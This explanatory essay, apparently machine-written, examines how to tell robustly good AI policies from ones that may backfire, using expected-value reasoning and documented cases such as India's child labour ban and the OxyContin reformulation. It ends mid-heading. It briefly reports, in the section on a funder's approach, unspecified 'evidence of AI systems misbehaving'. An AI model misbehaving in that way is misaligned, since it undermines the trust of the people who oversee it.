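# Telling robustly good AI policies from ones that may do net harm

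## What does it mean for a policy's net sign to be unclear?

AI policy consists of the laws, spending programmes and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Any such measure has several effects, some helpful and some harmful. The *net sign* of a policy is positive if its combined effects leave a stated outcome better than it would otherwise have been, and negative if they leave it worse. For many AI proposals, experts disagree about the net sign or admit that they do not know it.

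In May 2025, an advocate of AI legislation published a list of eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had developed far enough for a legislature or a company to adopt. The advocate complained that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate and that good ideas were going unused. One reader replied that there should be more ideas than drafts, because some policies that look promising at first turn out to be net-negative or impractical. The reader then gave quick verdicts on ten of the eleven policies, leaving out strict liability.

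| Proposal | What it would do | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall profits clause | Commit AI firms in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI | Robustly good, but not on the critical path |
| Antitrust waiver | Let developers agree on minimum safety standards without fear of prosecution | Seems robustly good |
| Strict liability | Make it easier to hold developers liable for harm their AI causes | None given |
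| Visa reform | Let AI researchers move to the US more easily | Sign hard to determine: espionage |
| Insurance requirements | Oblige developers to carry a minimum amount of cover | Sign hard to determine: moral hazard |
| Public grant funding | Earmark federal research money for AI safety | Hard to make sure the money goes to anything useful |
| Global crisis hotline | Connect governments during an AI emergency | Seems robustly good |
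| Compute monitoring | Track large clusters of AI chips | Seems robustly good |
| Boycott of lethal autonomous weapons | Ban such weapons, or boycott the companies that make them | Sign hard to determine: unstable equilibrium |
| Industry standards | Press companies to follow voluntary best practices | Pessimistic: may create a false sense of security |
| Structured access | Give outside researchers controlled access to AI models | Companies will offer it anyway, or a mandate will cost too much political capital |

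The reader called these verdicts "hot-takes" and claimed no professional standing in policy, so they are hypotheses to examine. The reader gave a word or two of reasoning for each of the three doubtful proposals. One reason is moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. Another is "unstable equilibrium", which the reader did not explain but which probably means a restraint that lasts only as long as every major power keeps to it. The reader gave no reasons for the three proposals that "seem robustly good".

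The list's author did not dispute any of the verdicts. The author replied that some filtering was appropriate and that a community could reasonably propose five to ten times as many ideas as it writes up, but objected to spending five to ten times as many hours on proposing as on drafting. More important for this subject, the author also conceded that the field had no process for rigorously comparing such ideas and choosing among them.

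### Outcome, baseline and sign

A policy's net sign is always relative to a particular *outcome*, such as the yearly number of serious AI accidents or the probability of a catastrophe. The same policy can be positive for one outcome and negative for another. For example, compulsory insurance might get victims paid faster but also make developers less careful, and so cause more accidents. People who disagree about whether a policy "works" sometimes have different outcomes in mind.

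The comparison is with a *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the policy, which is seldom the same as present conditions. Suppose a country has 100 serious AI accidents a year and, as AI use spreads, would have 150 a year by 2030. Its parliament passes a safety law, and in 2030 there are 130. Compared with the baseline, the law prevented 20 accidents that year, so its net sign is positive, even though accidents rose by 30 and critics may well blame the law. Much of the urgency in the 2025 list came from its author's baseline, a status quo "likely to end in catastrophe". Anyone who holds that view has less to lose from a risky measure than someone who expects things to go tolerably well without it.

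*Sign uncertainty* is serious doubt about whether the net effect is good or bad, as distinct from doubt about its size. A measure that will prevent somewhere between 10 and 1,000 accidents has a very uncertain size and a perfectly clear sign. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance programme of a large philanthropic funder, worked through the practical difference in 2020, in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Take a grant of $1 million with a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is

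(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units.

Now take a grant with the same 40% chance of the benefit, a 40% chance of achieving nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units.

The risky grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. Muehlhauser concluded that a funder who bets on long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. The arithmetic also shows that a policy with an unclear sign can still have a positive expected value. Whether to go ahead also depends on what else the money could buy and whether anyone could undo the harm.

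A policy is *robustly good* if it should help under every causal model and scenario that informed analysts take seriously, and if any harm it does would be small or reversible. The definition allows some risk because every policy has some small chance of making things worse. In a triage of proposals, robustly good is one of five verdicts, alongside good if redesigned, test first, sign unclear and likely harmful. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses a similar standard, which it calls "low-regret". Under that standard, a measure should target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk proves unlikely. It should also avoid handicapping the more cautious laboratories and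 countries, and avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody could later misuse. The last two conditions are the most demanding because they require a forecast of how rivals and future officials will behave.

A policy *backfires* when it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. A rule that costs too much or changes nothing has failed without backfiring. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives an example in a formal model. One company creates a general-purpose AI system, a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, and the two bargain in advance over how to divide the revenue. The technology has two attributes, safety and performance, and a regulator can set safety standards for one firm or both. A weak standard on the specialist alone can reduce safety, even though regulating a technology's use rather than the technology itself may seem sensible.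 Stronger standards on both firms act as a commitment device and can raise both safety and performance above what the firms would reach without regulation. This theoretical result shows that a backfire can happen when every player acts rationally, but not how often one does. In the model, the sign depends on how strict a rule is and which firms it covers, so safety regulation in general has no single sign.

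### Causes, forecasts and values

Analysts who agree on the outcome and the baseline can still disagree about a policy's sign, most often because they disagree about causes. Strict rules in democracies might make AI safer by forcing developers to take more care, but they might also push development towards states with lower safety standards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) considers it unclear whether restricting innovation in liberal democracies would lower the long-term probability of catastrophe, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Both mechanisms are plausible, and the sign depends on which is stronger. Evidence could in principle inform such disputes, for instance data on how often firms or researchers relocate when rules tighten.

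A policy's net sign can also be unclear because forecasts of AI are uncertain. A measure that would be wise just before a dangerous technology arrives can be wasteful or harmful if that technology is decades away. In Winter and Bullock's example, detailed rules on nuclear weapons written before anyone was developing them would probably have been foolish, but hardly anyone could defend a free market in them afterwards.

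Yet people who disagree about forecasts can still agree about policy. The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, both from April 2025, describe very different futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario, put their median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything between 2030 and 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Late in 2025 the two groups compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* and found that they supported many of the same measures, including transparency rules for frontier developers, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

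Some of their shared predictions now look wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Fist and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics. Their agreement on policy still holds because it never depended on the timing. That is a fair sign of robustness, though six people looking for common ground are a small sample of informed opinion.

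Values can divide people who agree on every fact. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks whether humanity should build AI far beyond human ability, and deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine and stretch this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching, in expected years of life, whenever

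(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. On this accounting a permanent ban has a negative sign even at odds of disaster that most people would find appalling. An evaluator who also counts all the generations that might come later will weigh extinction far more heavily, and can reach the opposite sign from the same probabilities. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work, and notes that his own earlier research found very long delays could be justified on such a view.

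The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the threshold at about 33%. The conflict of interests remains under either assumption, since a delay that makes the young safer may deprive the old and the gravely ill of their only chance of a cure. No experiment can settle whose interests should count for more. Watney makes the same distinction in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, arguing that value conflicts belong to the democratic process, while many other disputes over AI policy are about which future will arrive, an uncertainty governments can hedge against.

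### How the worry took hold in AI policy

The usual formulation of the problem comes from a 2020 article by Muehlhauser, who wrote that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would, if achieved, clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce or increase catastrophic risk, or whether faster AI development would help by making politics less zero-sum or hurt by leaving less time for safety work. He had encountered such doubts more often in AI governance than in some other areas funded by Open Philanthropy, including technical research on AI safety. The funder therefore put much of its AI governance money into research, training and advice, along with advocacy for the few goals it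 had come to think would help.

A year later, Muehlhauser reported more bluntly in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field and found "very little consensus" on which were net-positive. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and there was perhaps less agreement than a few years before. He suspected that the cause was ignorance about fundamental questions, and that research had so far done little to reduce it.

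The funder then commissioned a systematic survey of expert opinion from the think tank Rethink Priorities. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single intervention; in global health, the equivalent would be to develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals, suggested others, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and described the overall plan they thought could bring humanity through safely. Rethink Priorities restricts how readers may share the results. The researchers chose people they believed to be knowledgeable about the school of AI governance concerned with the very long term, and these people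 answered before ChatGPT changed the politics of the subject, so even a strong majority among them would not have amounted to agreement among informed analysts at large.

In 2023 Muehlhauser named twelve US policies that he tentatively favoured. Several would control the inputs to frontier AI: export controls on the models themselves, security features on advanced chips, a tracking system for those chips, licences for large clusters and for frontier development, and a way to shut down big training runs quickly. Others would impose duties on developers, such as information security, independent testing, incident reporting and clearer liability. The rest were public funding for safety research and defensive security research, and a narrow antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. He warned that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might prove net-negative,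 even if his general picture was right. For example, funding safety research could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control if the government specified the research too loosely.

One footnote records that he changed his mind about subsidies for American chip-making and AI research. He had weakly favoured them a year earlier, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis "could flip me back". He thought skilled immigration might be an exception, but was unsure about that too. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response appeared among the comments, criticised the list for a different reason. He feared that security features on chips would amount to mass surveillance of computing and would defeat their own purpose by driving much activity underground.

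The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, no longer treats these doubts as a reason to stick mostly to research. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's 2020 questions as a description of the early days. Since then, they write, AI progress has sped up, expert concern has widened, and new evidence has emerged of AI systems misbehaving. The work they find valuable includes proposals to require safety practices of large developers, including California's SB 53. They still see substantial disagreement about how policies affect risks and benefits, and they are typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered funding to vet policy ideas because promising ones "typically need more development and debate".

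Caleb Watney took over the funder's US AI policy work from Muehlhauser in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney wants to back measures that keep options open and are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible". His clearest example is a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates AI models, which he says would cost about $84 million a year and have essentially no downside. His test works well when people disagree about forecasts, but it helps less when they disagree about what a measure would do, since a measure can have the same hidden flaw on every timeline.

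In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest essay for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh calls near-term AI policy confusing except for two recommendations. He reports that some ideas that look great at first fail once he traces their effects through a concrete scenario.

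## How often, and in what ways, do well-meant policies backfire?

Objections to an AI policy usually start with a story about how it could go wrong, and plausible stories are easy to invent. Past policies provide a check on these stories, because researchers have studied some of them well enough to say which did harm and how. Among properly evaluated policies, outright backfires are uncommon, while having no detectable effect is very common. Most laws have never been evaluated this way, so nobody knows how often regulation as a whole backfires.

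### Harmful results in crime prevention

The best count of how often well-meant programmes backfire comes from criminology. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) examined 15 systematic reviews of programmes aimed at individual offenders, children or families, from parent training and mentoring to military-style boot camps. The reviews covered 574 studies with 645 separate results. Of those results, 232 showed less offending, 391 showed no clear effect, and 22, or 3.4%, showed harm.

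Welsh and Rocque counted a result as harmful if people in the programme offended more than the comparison group and the difference was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a programme that does nothing at all has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, and half of those flukes will make it look harmful. If none of the programmes had any effect, luck alone would therefore produce about

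645 × 0.025 ≈ 16

harmful results. That assumption is too gloomy, since many of the programmes clearly worked. If the 232 good results were all genuine and the other 413 came from programmes with no effect, luck would produce about 413 × 0.025 ≈ 10. So somewhere between 10 and 16 of the 22 could be flukes, which leaves 6 to 12 that probably are not, or 1% to 2% of all the results. Even this surplus is not certain. If no programme had any effect, chance would still produce 22 or more harmful results about one time in eleven.

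The harm was also concentrated in certain kinds of programme. Drug courts, which put offenders into supervised treatment, had 71 good results and five harmful ones out of 154, and chance would account for about four of the harmful ones. Boot camps also had five harmful results, but out of only 43, where chance would account for one. Scared Straight, a programme of prison visits meant to frighten teenagers out of crime, had two harmful results, five neutral ones and no good ones. One popular explanation is "deviancy training", in which delinquent teenagers who spend time together win each other's admiration by misbehaving. All four of the harmful programmes for juveniles were run in groups, but so are many successful ones.

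The count could also be too low. A small study can easily miss a real harm and report no clear effect. Also, 15 of the 22 harmful results came from unpublished work, which a search of journals alone would have missed. But one harmful result doesn't show that a programme is bad overall, and ten of the 22 studies reported neutral or good effects on other outcomes.

### Results with the wrong sign

Chance can also make a helpful measure look harmful, or the reverse. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a *sign error* and define its rate as the probability that a statistically significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The rate depends on a study's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

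An estimate normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much estimates would vary if researchers repeated the study. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, a study has an 80% chance of finding a significant result (80% power), and only about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. That proportion rises to roughly one in twenty when the true effect is 0.65 standard errors, which gives 10% power. As power falls further, it approaches one half.

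Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the rest 48%. The standard error of this 8-point gap was 3.3 points, so only a gap of more than about 6.5 points, in either direction, would have been statistically significant. But other research on the sex ratio at birth suggests that the true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a survey of this size would have a 4.9% chance of finding a significant gap in the right direction and a 1.1% chance of finding one in the wrong direction. Nearly one in five significant results would then have the wrong sign. If the true difference were a tenth of a point, 46% of them would.

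*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* questions the usefulness of the idea and argues that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters. Under either approach, an evaluation too small to detect a plausible effect is also a poor guide to the effect's direction.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of carbon pricing and concluded that at least 17 of 21 schemes had cut emissions. In *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) kept only the estimates with adequate power and a low risk of bias. This left 91 estimates, and nine schemes had a demonstrated effect, eight of them in China. The original analysis took the true effect to be a 10.4% cut in emissions. If the true effect is half that, the typical estimate has about a 10% chance of detecting it. At roughly that level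 of power, sign errors start to matter, meaning that a policy that cuts emissions can appear to raise them. Piseddu and colleagues point out that such noisy evidence cannot show that carbon pricing fails, either.

### Looking for a rate for regulation

Even an exact backfire rate for crime prevention would be a poor guide to how often regulations backfire. Researchers can usually compare the few hundred people in a boot camp with similar people who did not attend, but a national law applies to everybody at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Companies also have lawyers, budgets and the freedom to relocate, so they can adapt to a rule in ways that a teenager on probation cannot. Welsh and Rocque looked only at offending by the participants, whereas much of the harm from a regulation may fall on other people.

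A closer match is *The scientific basis for law as a public health tool* (Moulton, Mercer and colleagues, 2009), which found 65 systematic reviews covering 52 public health laws. On that evidence, 27 of the laws were effective, one was ineffective and one was harmful, while the evidence on the other 23 was insufficient. One harmful law out of the 29 with enough evidence to judge is again 3.4%, but the match with the crime figure is a coincidence. Because the sample contains only one harmful law, the true rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 18%. The sample probably also makes laws look better than they are, since laws that fail badly tend not to last long enough to attract several evaluations.

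Treaties have a worse record. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review of 224 studies, which found measurable progress towards a treaty's goals only in trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the analysis covered 53 treaties and that some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with human rights practices deteriorating and child labour rising after it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties to gain diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. But these governments' records might have worsened anyway, so the treaty may not have caused the decline.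 The more useful finding for anyone drafting an AI treaty is that, outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions were the only design choice that seemed to help, while provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

Selective publication distorts most estimates of how well policies work. DellaVigna and Linos's *RCTs to scale* compared trials of "nudges" (small changes in how people are offered a choice) published in academic journals with trials run by two government units. The government trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, less than the published ones did, and selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. Queen Mary University of London's *Nudges fail more often than is reported, experts warn* describes an analysis of 65 articles on behavioural interventions that had failed, some by making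 the problem worse. This analysis has the opposite bias because the researchers looked only for failures, so it cannot give a failure rate.

Governments could supply better figures, but most do not collect them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2021 that only a third of its members systematically required an evaluation of laws after adoption, a share that had hardly changed since 2014. It noted that governments worry about political damage if they are shown to have made a bad decision.

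As a starting estimate, perhaps a few per cent of measures worsen the outcome they target, and a far larger share have no detectable effect. This is a guess from three imperfect samples, none of which includes a law on AI. The estimate for a particular policy should change a lot if someone identifies a specific chain of causes by which that policy could worsen the outcome. The cases of backfire below are among the best documented.

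### India's ban on child labour

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from certain occupations and industries. If the ban reduced what one child could earn, the family might send another out to work. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) examines this possibility using employment surveys from before and after the ban. Its main test compares children of the same age with and without a brother or sister young enough for the ban to cover.

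This seems to have happened. After the ban, children in the affected families became more likely to work than the comparison children, and children's wages fell relative to adults'. The increase in child work was largest among poor families and in places where the banned industries mattered most to the local labour market or inspections were more likely. A general trend in Indian employment would not easily produce that pattern.

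A ban on child labour can make children work more because employers who risk a fine will pay a child less, and a family living near subsistence has to make up the lost income. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a week on top of what the parents earn. At 10 rupees an hour, a child has to work 10 hours. If the ban pushes the wage down to 8 rupees, the child has to work 12.5 hours.

Whether families became poorer is less clear. In an earlier working paper, Bharadwaj and colleagues reported that households were worse off in spending, calories and assets, but in the published version they found no economically meaningful change in assets or calories. Child labour could have risen without families becoming poorer, since the children's extra work may have prevented it. Younger children were still harmed, because fewer of them took part in schooling. The study also measured only relative changes.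 It found that affected children worked more than other children did, which does not show that the ban raised the total number of child workers in India.

Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van, whose theory underlies the study, argued in 1998 that if every employer stopped hiring children, adult wages might rise enough for families to manage without their children's earnings. A partial ban that only makes children cheaper to employ would not have this effect. Paying poor families directly would also reduce their need for children's earnings, but it would require public spending that a simple ban avoids.

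### The woodpecker and the chainsaw

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the south-eastern United States, preferably ones more than 70 years old. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects it, and by the mid-1980s regulators and courts had extended that protection to the bird's habitat. A landowner with woodpeckers could therefore lose the right to cut timber. One estimate put the timber revenue lost under 1985 guidelines at about $196,000 per colony. A landowner with suitable trees but no woodpeckers could legally fell the trees before any birds arrived.

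Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners destroyed habitat preemptively, using records of more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners near woodpeckers were more likely to harvest, and harvested younger trees. A companion paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), controlled for tree species, type of owner and the productivity or value of the timber. It found that an increase from 3 to 66 known woodpecker colonies within 10 miles of a plot lowered the age at harvest by about 2.5 years, against an average harvest age of about 48.

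The average of 2.5 years probably reflects drastic decisions by a few owners. If a tenth of owners cut their pines at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years, and those owners would have no old pines left. One landowner, Ben Cone, did roughly this after the government restricted logging on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres to protect 12 colonies. He began clearing potential habitat on the rest.

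The statistical evidence is weaker than the anecdotal evidence. The effect was significant only in models that accounted for trees not yet cut. When Lueck and Michael repeated the analysis with a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997, they found little sign of early felling. They suggest that the survey's more limited information about the timber could have biased the estimates, or that the incentive may have faded because enforcement had become more flexible.

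Part of that flexibility was designed specifically to fix the problem. The first "safe harbor" programme began in North Carolina in 1995, in the area of the survey with the most woodpeckers. An owner agrees to maintain habitat for the birds already present, and the government promises no further restrictions if more arrive, so the owner has no reason to fear new woodpeckers. States Newsroom's *Conservationists worry Endangered Species Act changes could threaten recovery efforts* (2026) describes a version in Louisiana that even lets owners remove the additional nesting trees if they give 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds.

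Despite early felling on private land, the Act seems to have helped the bird overall. Around 1995 there were about 4,600 colonies, roughly four-fifths of them on public land, where managers gain nothing personally from cutting early. By 2020 the Fish and Wildlife Service estimated 7,800, up from between 1,500 and 3,500 in the 1960s, and in 2024 it moved the species from "endangered" to the less serious category of "threatened". These figures don't show what would have happened without the Act, and the Service has also built nesting boxes and planted faster-growing pines. But a recovery on this scale would be surprising if the law's net effect on the species had been strongly negative.

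In July 2026 the Department of the Interior announced a change that may provide more evidence. It would no longer treat habitat destruction as harm to a species. This removes both the motive for felling trees early and the main restraint on felling them at all. The law professor Karrigan Börk told States Newsroom that owners would no longer need safe harbor agreements, because they could cut down the trees.

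### Payments for destroying a greenhouse gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, some factories could burn the gas and sell carbon credits for it. The accounting rules then in force counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 each.

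Michael Wara estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on these credits, while capturing and destroying the waste gas would cost less than €100 million. He also calculated that some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

The clearest evidence that factories responded comes from Russia. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied every Russian project that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or another industrial gas, sulphur hexafluoride. They found that all the projects raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the rules let them earn credits for the increase. Although the study covers only a small number of plants, the timing and uniformity of the response make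 an innocent explanation unlikely.

The factories presumably burned most of the additional gas, so the harm came mainly from the credits. Each unjustified credit allowed its buyer to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide without a matching reduction elsewhere. The scheme still had benefits. Atmospheric measurements indicate that global emissions of HFC-23 fell sharply in the late 2000s, when many factories in developing countries were burning the gas for credits. The scheme's net effect on the climate depends on how many of the credits represented gas that the factories would otherwise have released, which is still hard to establish.

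Regulators could repair the scheme by limiting how much waste gas per tonne of refrigerant could earn credits, so that producing more gas would not pay. Or they could stop paying, as the European Union did in 2013 when it barred these credits from its carbon market. In 2016, governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to require factories to destroy the gas as far as practicable, a rule that gives them no reason to produce more of it.

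### The reformulation of OxyContin

In August 2010 the manufacturer of the opioid painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, and so harder to snort or inject. The change was a company decision approved by the US regulator, not a law, but public health researchers treat it as a test of supply restrictions because it made one drug harder to misuse nationwide almost overnight.

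People misused OxyContin less after its reformulation, but many moved to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation, and climbed fastest where heroin and prescription opioids had been easiest to get. They attributed the quadrupling of the heroin death rate to the reformulation. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, and found that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common.

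Whether the new pill backfired depends on the outcome measured and the period studied. It reduced misuse of OxyContin, but Evans and colleagues found no net change in deaths from heroin and prescription opioids together, because each death prevented was replaced by one from heroin, which makes the change useless on that measure rather than harmful. With more years of data, Powell and Pacula concluded in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021) that it had raised the total overdose rate by stimulating the growth of illegal drug markets, including the market for fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. This later result is less certain because fentanyl reached different parts of the country at different times, partly for unrelated reasons, and over a decade those reasons become harder to separate from the effects of the new pill.

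None of the studies implies that the company should have kept selling the version that was easy to inject. People who had never misused opioids presumably benefited from the change, while the harm fell on those already dependent. The obvious remedy is to expand addiction treatment before cutting off a supply, so that dependent users have an alternative to buying from dealers.

### The appeal of predicting a backfire

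Four vivid cases make backfires seem more typical than they are. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found the same few recurring. One was the *perversity thesis*, the claim that an attempt to improve some part of society will worsen the problem it is meant to fix. Opponents had used it against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. It appeals to critics because it lets them share the reformers' aims while opposing everything they propose.

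Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but complained that people assert them far more often than they occur, often by reflex. He distinguished perversity from *futility*, the claim that a reform will change nothing. Welsh and Rocque's data support his view: 391 of their results showed no clear effect and only 22 showed harm, so a sceptic of crime prevention would usually have done better to predict futility than harm.

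Unintended effects can also be good. Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*, brought together 14 British officials, evaluators and researchers for a day's discussion. One of their examples was the ban on smoking in public places. Its designers had expected fewer heart deaths in the long term, but the number fell quickly. Evaluators who look only for harmful side effects will underestimate such policies.

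Seat belts are the standard example of a feared backfire that proved small. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and that this had cancelled out the lives saved by American safety rules. The mechanism is plausible, and it would mean that the rules had shifted some deaths from drivers to pedestrians. But *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) examined data from across the United States and found that greater seat-belt use reduced total traffic deaths, with no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The critics were right, however, that official hopes were too high, since the laws saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

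In all these cases the possible harm was easy to describe in advance. Seat belts and the reformulation of OxyContin had different results because people responded much more strongly to the reformulation. A seat belt gives a driver little extra reason to speed, but a dependent user who can no longer inject one drug has a pressing reason to find another. The first thing to ask about a possible harm is therefore how much people would gain from the behavior that causes it.

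### Which past regulations do AI rules resemble?

People often judge whether AI rules will backfire by looking at a past law. Sceptics cite the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Critics blame these reviews, and the lawsuits that follow them, for delaying clean energy. Supporters of AI regulation cite the Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting CFCs, and Sarbanes-Oxley, the accounting law passed after the Enron scandal, as successes. They argue that a few bad laws are weak evidence against AI rules unless sceptics can show that AI rules resemble those laws in particular, or that such failures outnumber the successes.

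The supporters have the stronger logical argument, but their examples are no more representative than the sceptics', because both sides chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. "AI regulation" is also too broad a category to have one precedent, so it makes more sense to compare particular rules by the incentives they create. The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol restricted specific substances that inspectors could measure and industry could replace. A rule requiring AI developers to report something countable has a lot in common with those bans, while one requiring a long written assessment before every release is closer to the environmental reviews, because anyone who wants delay can always demand another study.

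Supporters also argue that if careful people stop proposing rules for fear of a backfire, others will continue and may get something worse adopted. A flawed measure can do net good if it displaces a more harmful one. This argument needs evidence that a worse law is on the way, since otherwise it could justify almost any measure.

### A checklist of harmful paths

Few people look for side effects unprompted when they think up solutions. *Side effects may include* (2025) describes this tendency and argues that prompting people to list side effects would, on average, improve policy. It concedes that prompting may also lead people to give side effects too much weight and delay a worthwhile measure. The officials in Oliver and colleagues' workshop warned against an "illusion of control", the belief that a long enough list will catch everything. Some blamed unintended effects on vague goals, or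 on programmes that had worked locally and then spread without proper testing. They also observed that a costly or prominent policy is hard to change once it is in place, and that evidence of its side effects has to meet a higher standard than evidence of its benefits.

The questions below draw on these observations and the cases above. A "yes" points to a possible route to harm worth examining, and how much that route matters depends on the size of the likely response.

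| Question | How the harm arises | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Can people avoid the rule by acting before it applies to them? | They hurry to do what the rule would forbid | Early felling near woodpecker colonies |
| Does it reduce the income of the people it protects? | They do more of the harmful activity to make up the loss | India's child labour ban |
| Does it pay people according to how much of a problem they remove? | They create more of the problem | HFC-23 credits |
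| Is there a worse substitute within easy reach? | People switch to it | Heroin after the OxyContin reformulation |
| Will people take more risks because they feel protected? | Carelessness offsets the protection | Seat-belt laws, where the effect was small |
| Does it bring together people who encourage each other's bad behaviour? | They learn from each other | A disputed explanation for harmful juvenile programmes |
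| Can someone win credit for joining without changing anything? | The signature takes the place of action | Possibly the Convention on the Rights of the Child |
| Does it bind some of the people responsible and not others? | Those it does not bind take less care | The formal model in which a weak standard for specialist AI firms reduces safety |
| Has it worked only on a small scale? | Conditions elsewhere differ from those in the pilot | Local British health schemes that went national without proper testing |
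| Would it be hard to notice a failure, or to reverse it? | A mistake that officials could have corrected becomes permanent | Costly or prominent policies that gather political momentum |

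## What can regulatory impact assessment tell us when the sign is in doubt?

A checklist can identify possible harms, but it can't weigh them against a policy's benefits. Governments do that with *regulatory impact assessment* (RIA), a structured comparison of a proposed rule's costs and benefits with those of its alternatives, done before the rule is adopted. When it's unclear whether a policy would do more good than harm, an RIA is good at showing which assumption the answer depends on, but much worse at showing whether that assumption is true.

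### The guidance in force in 2026

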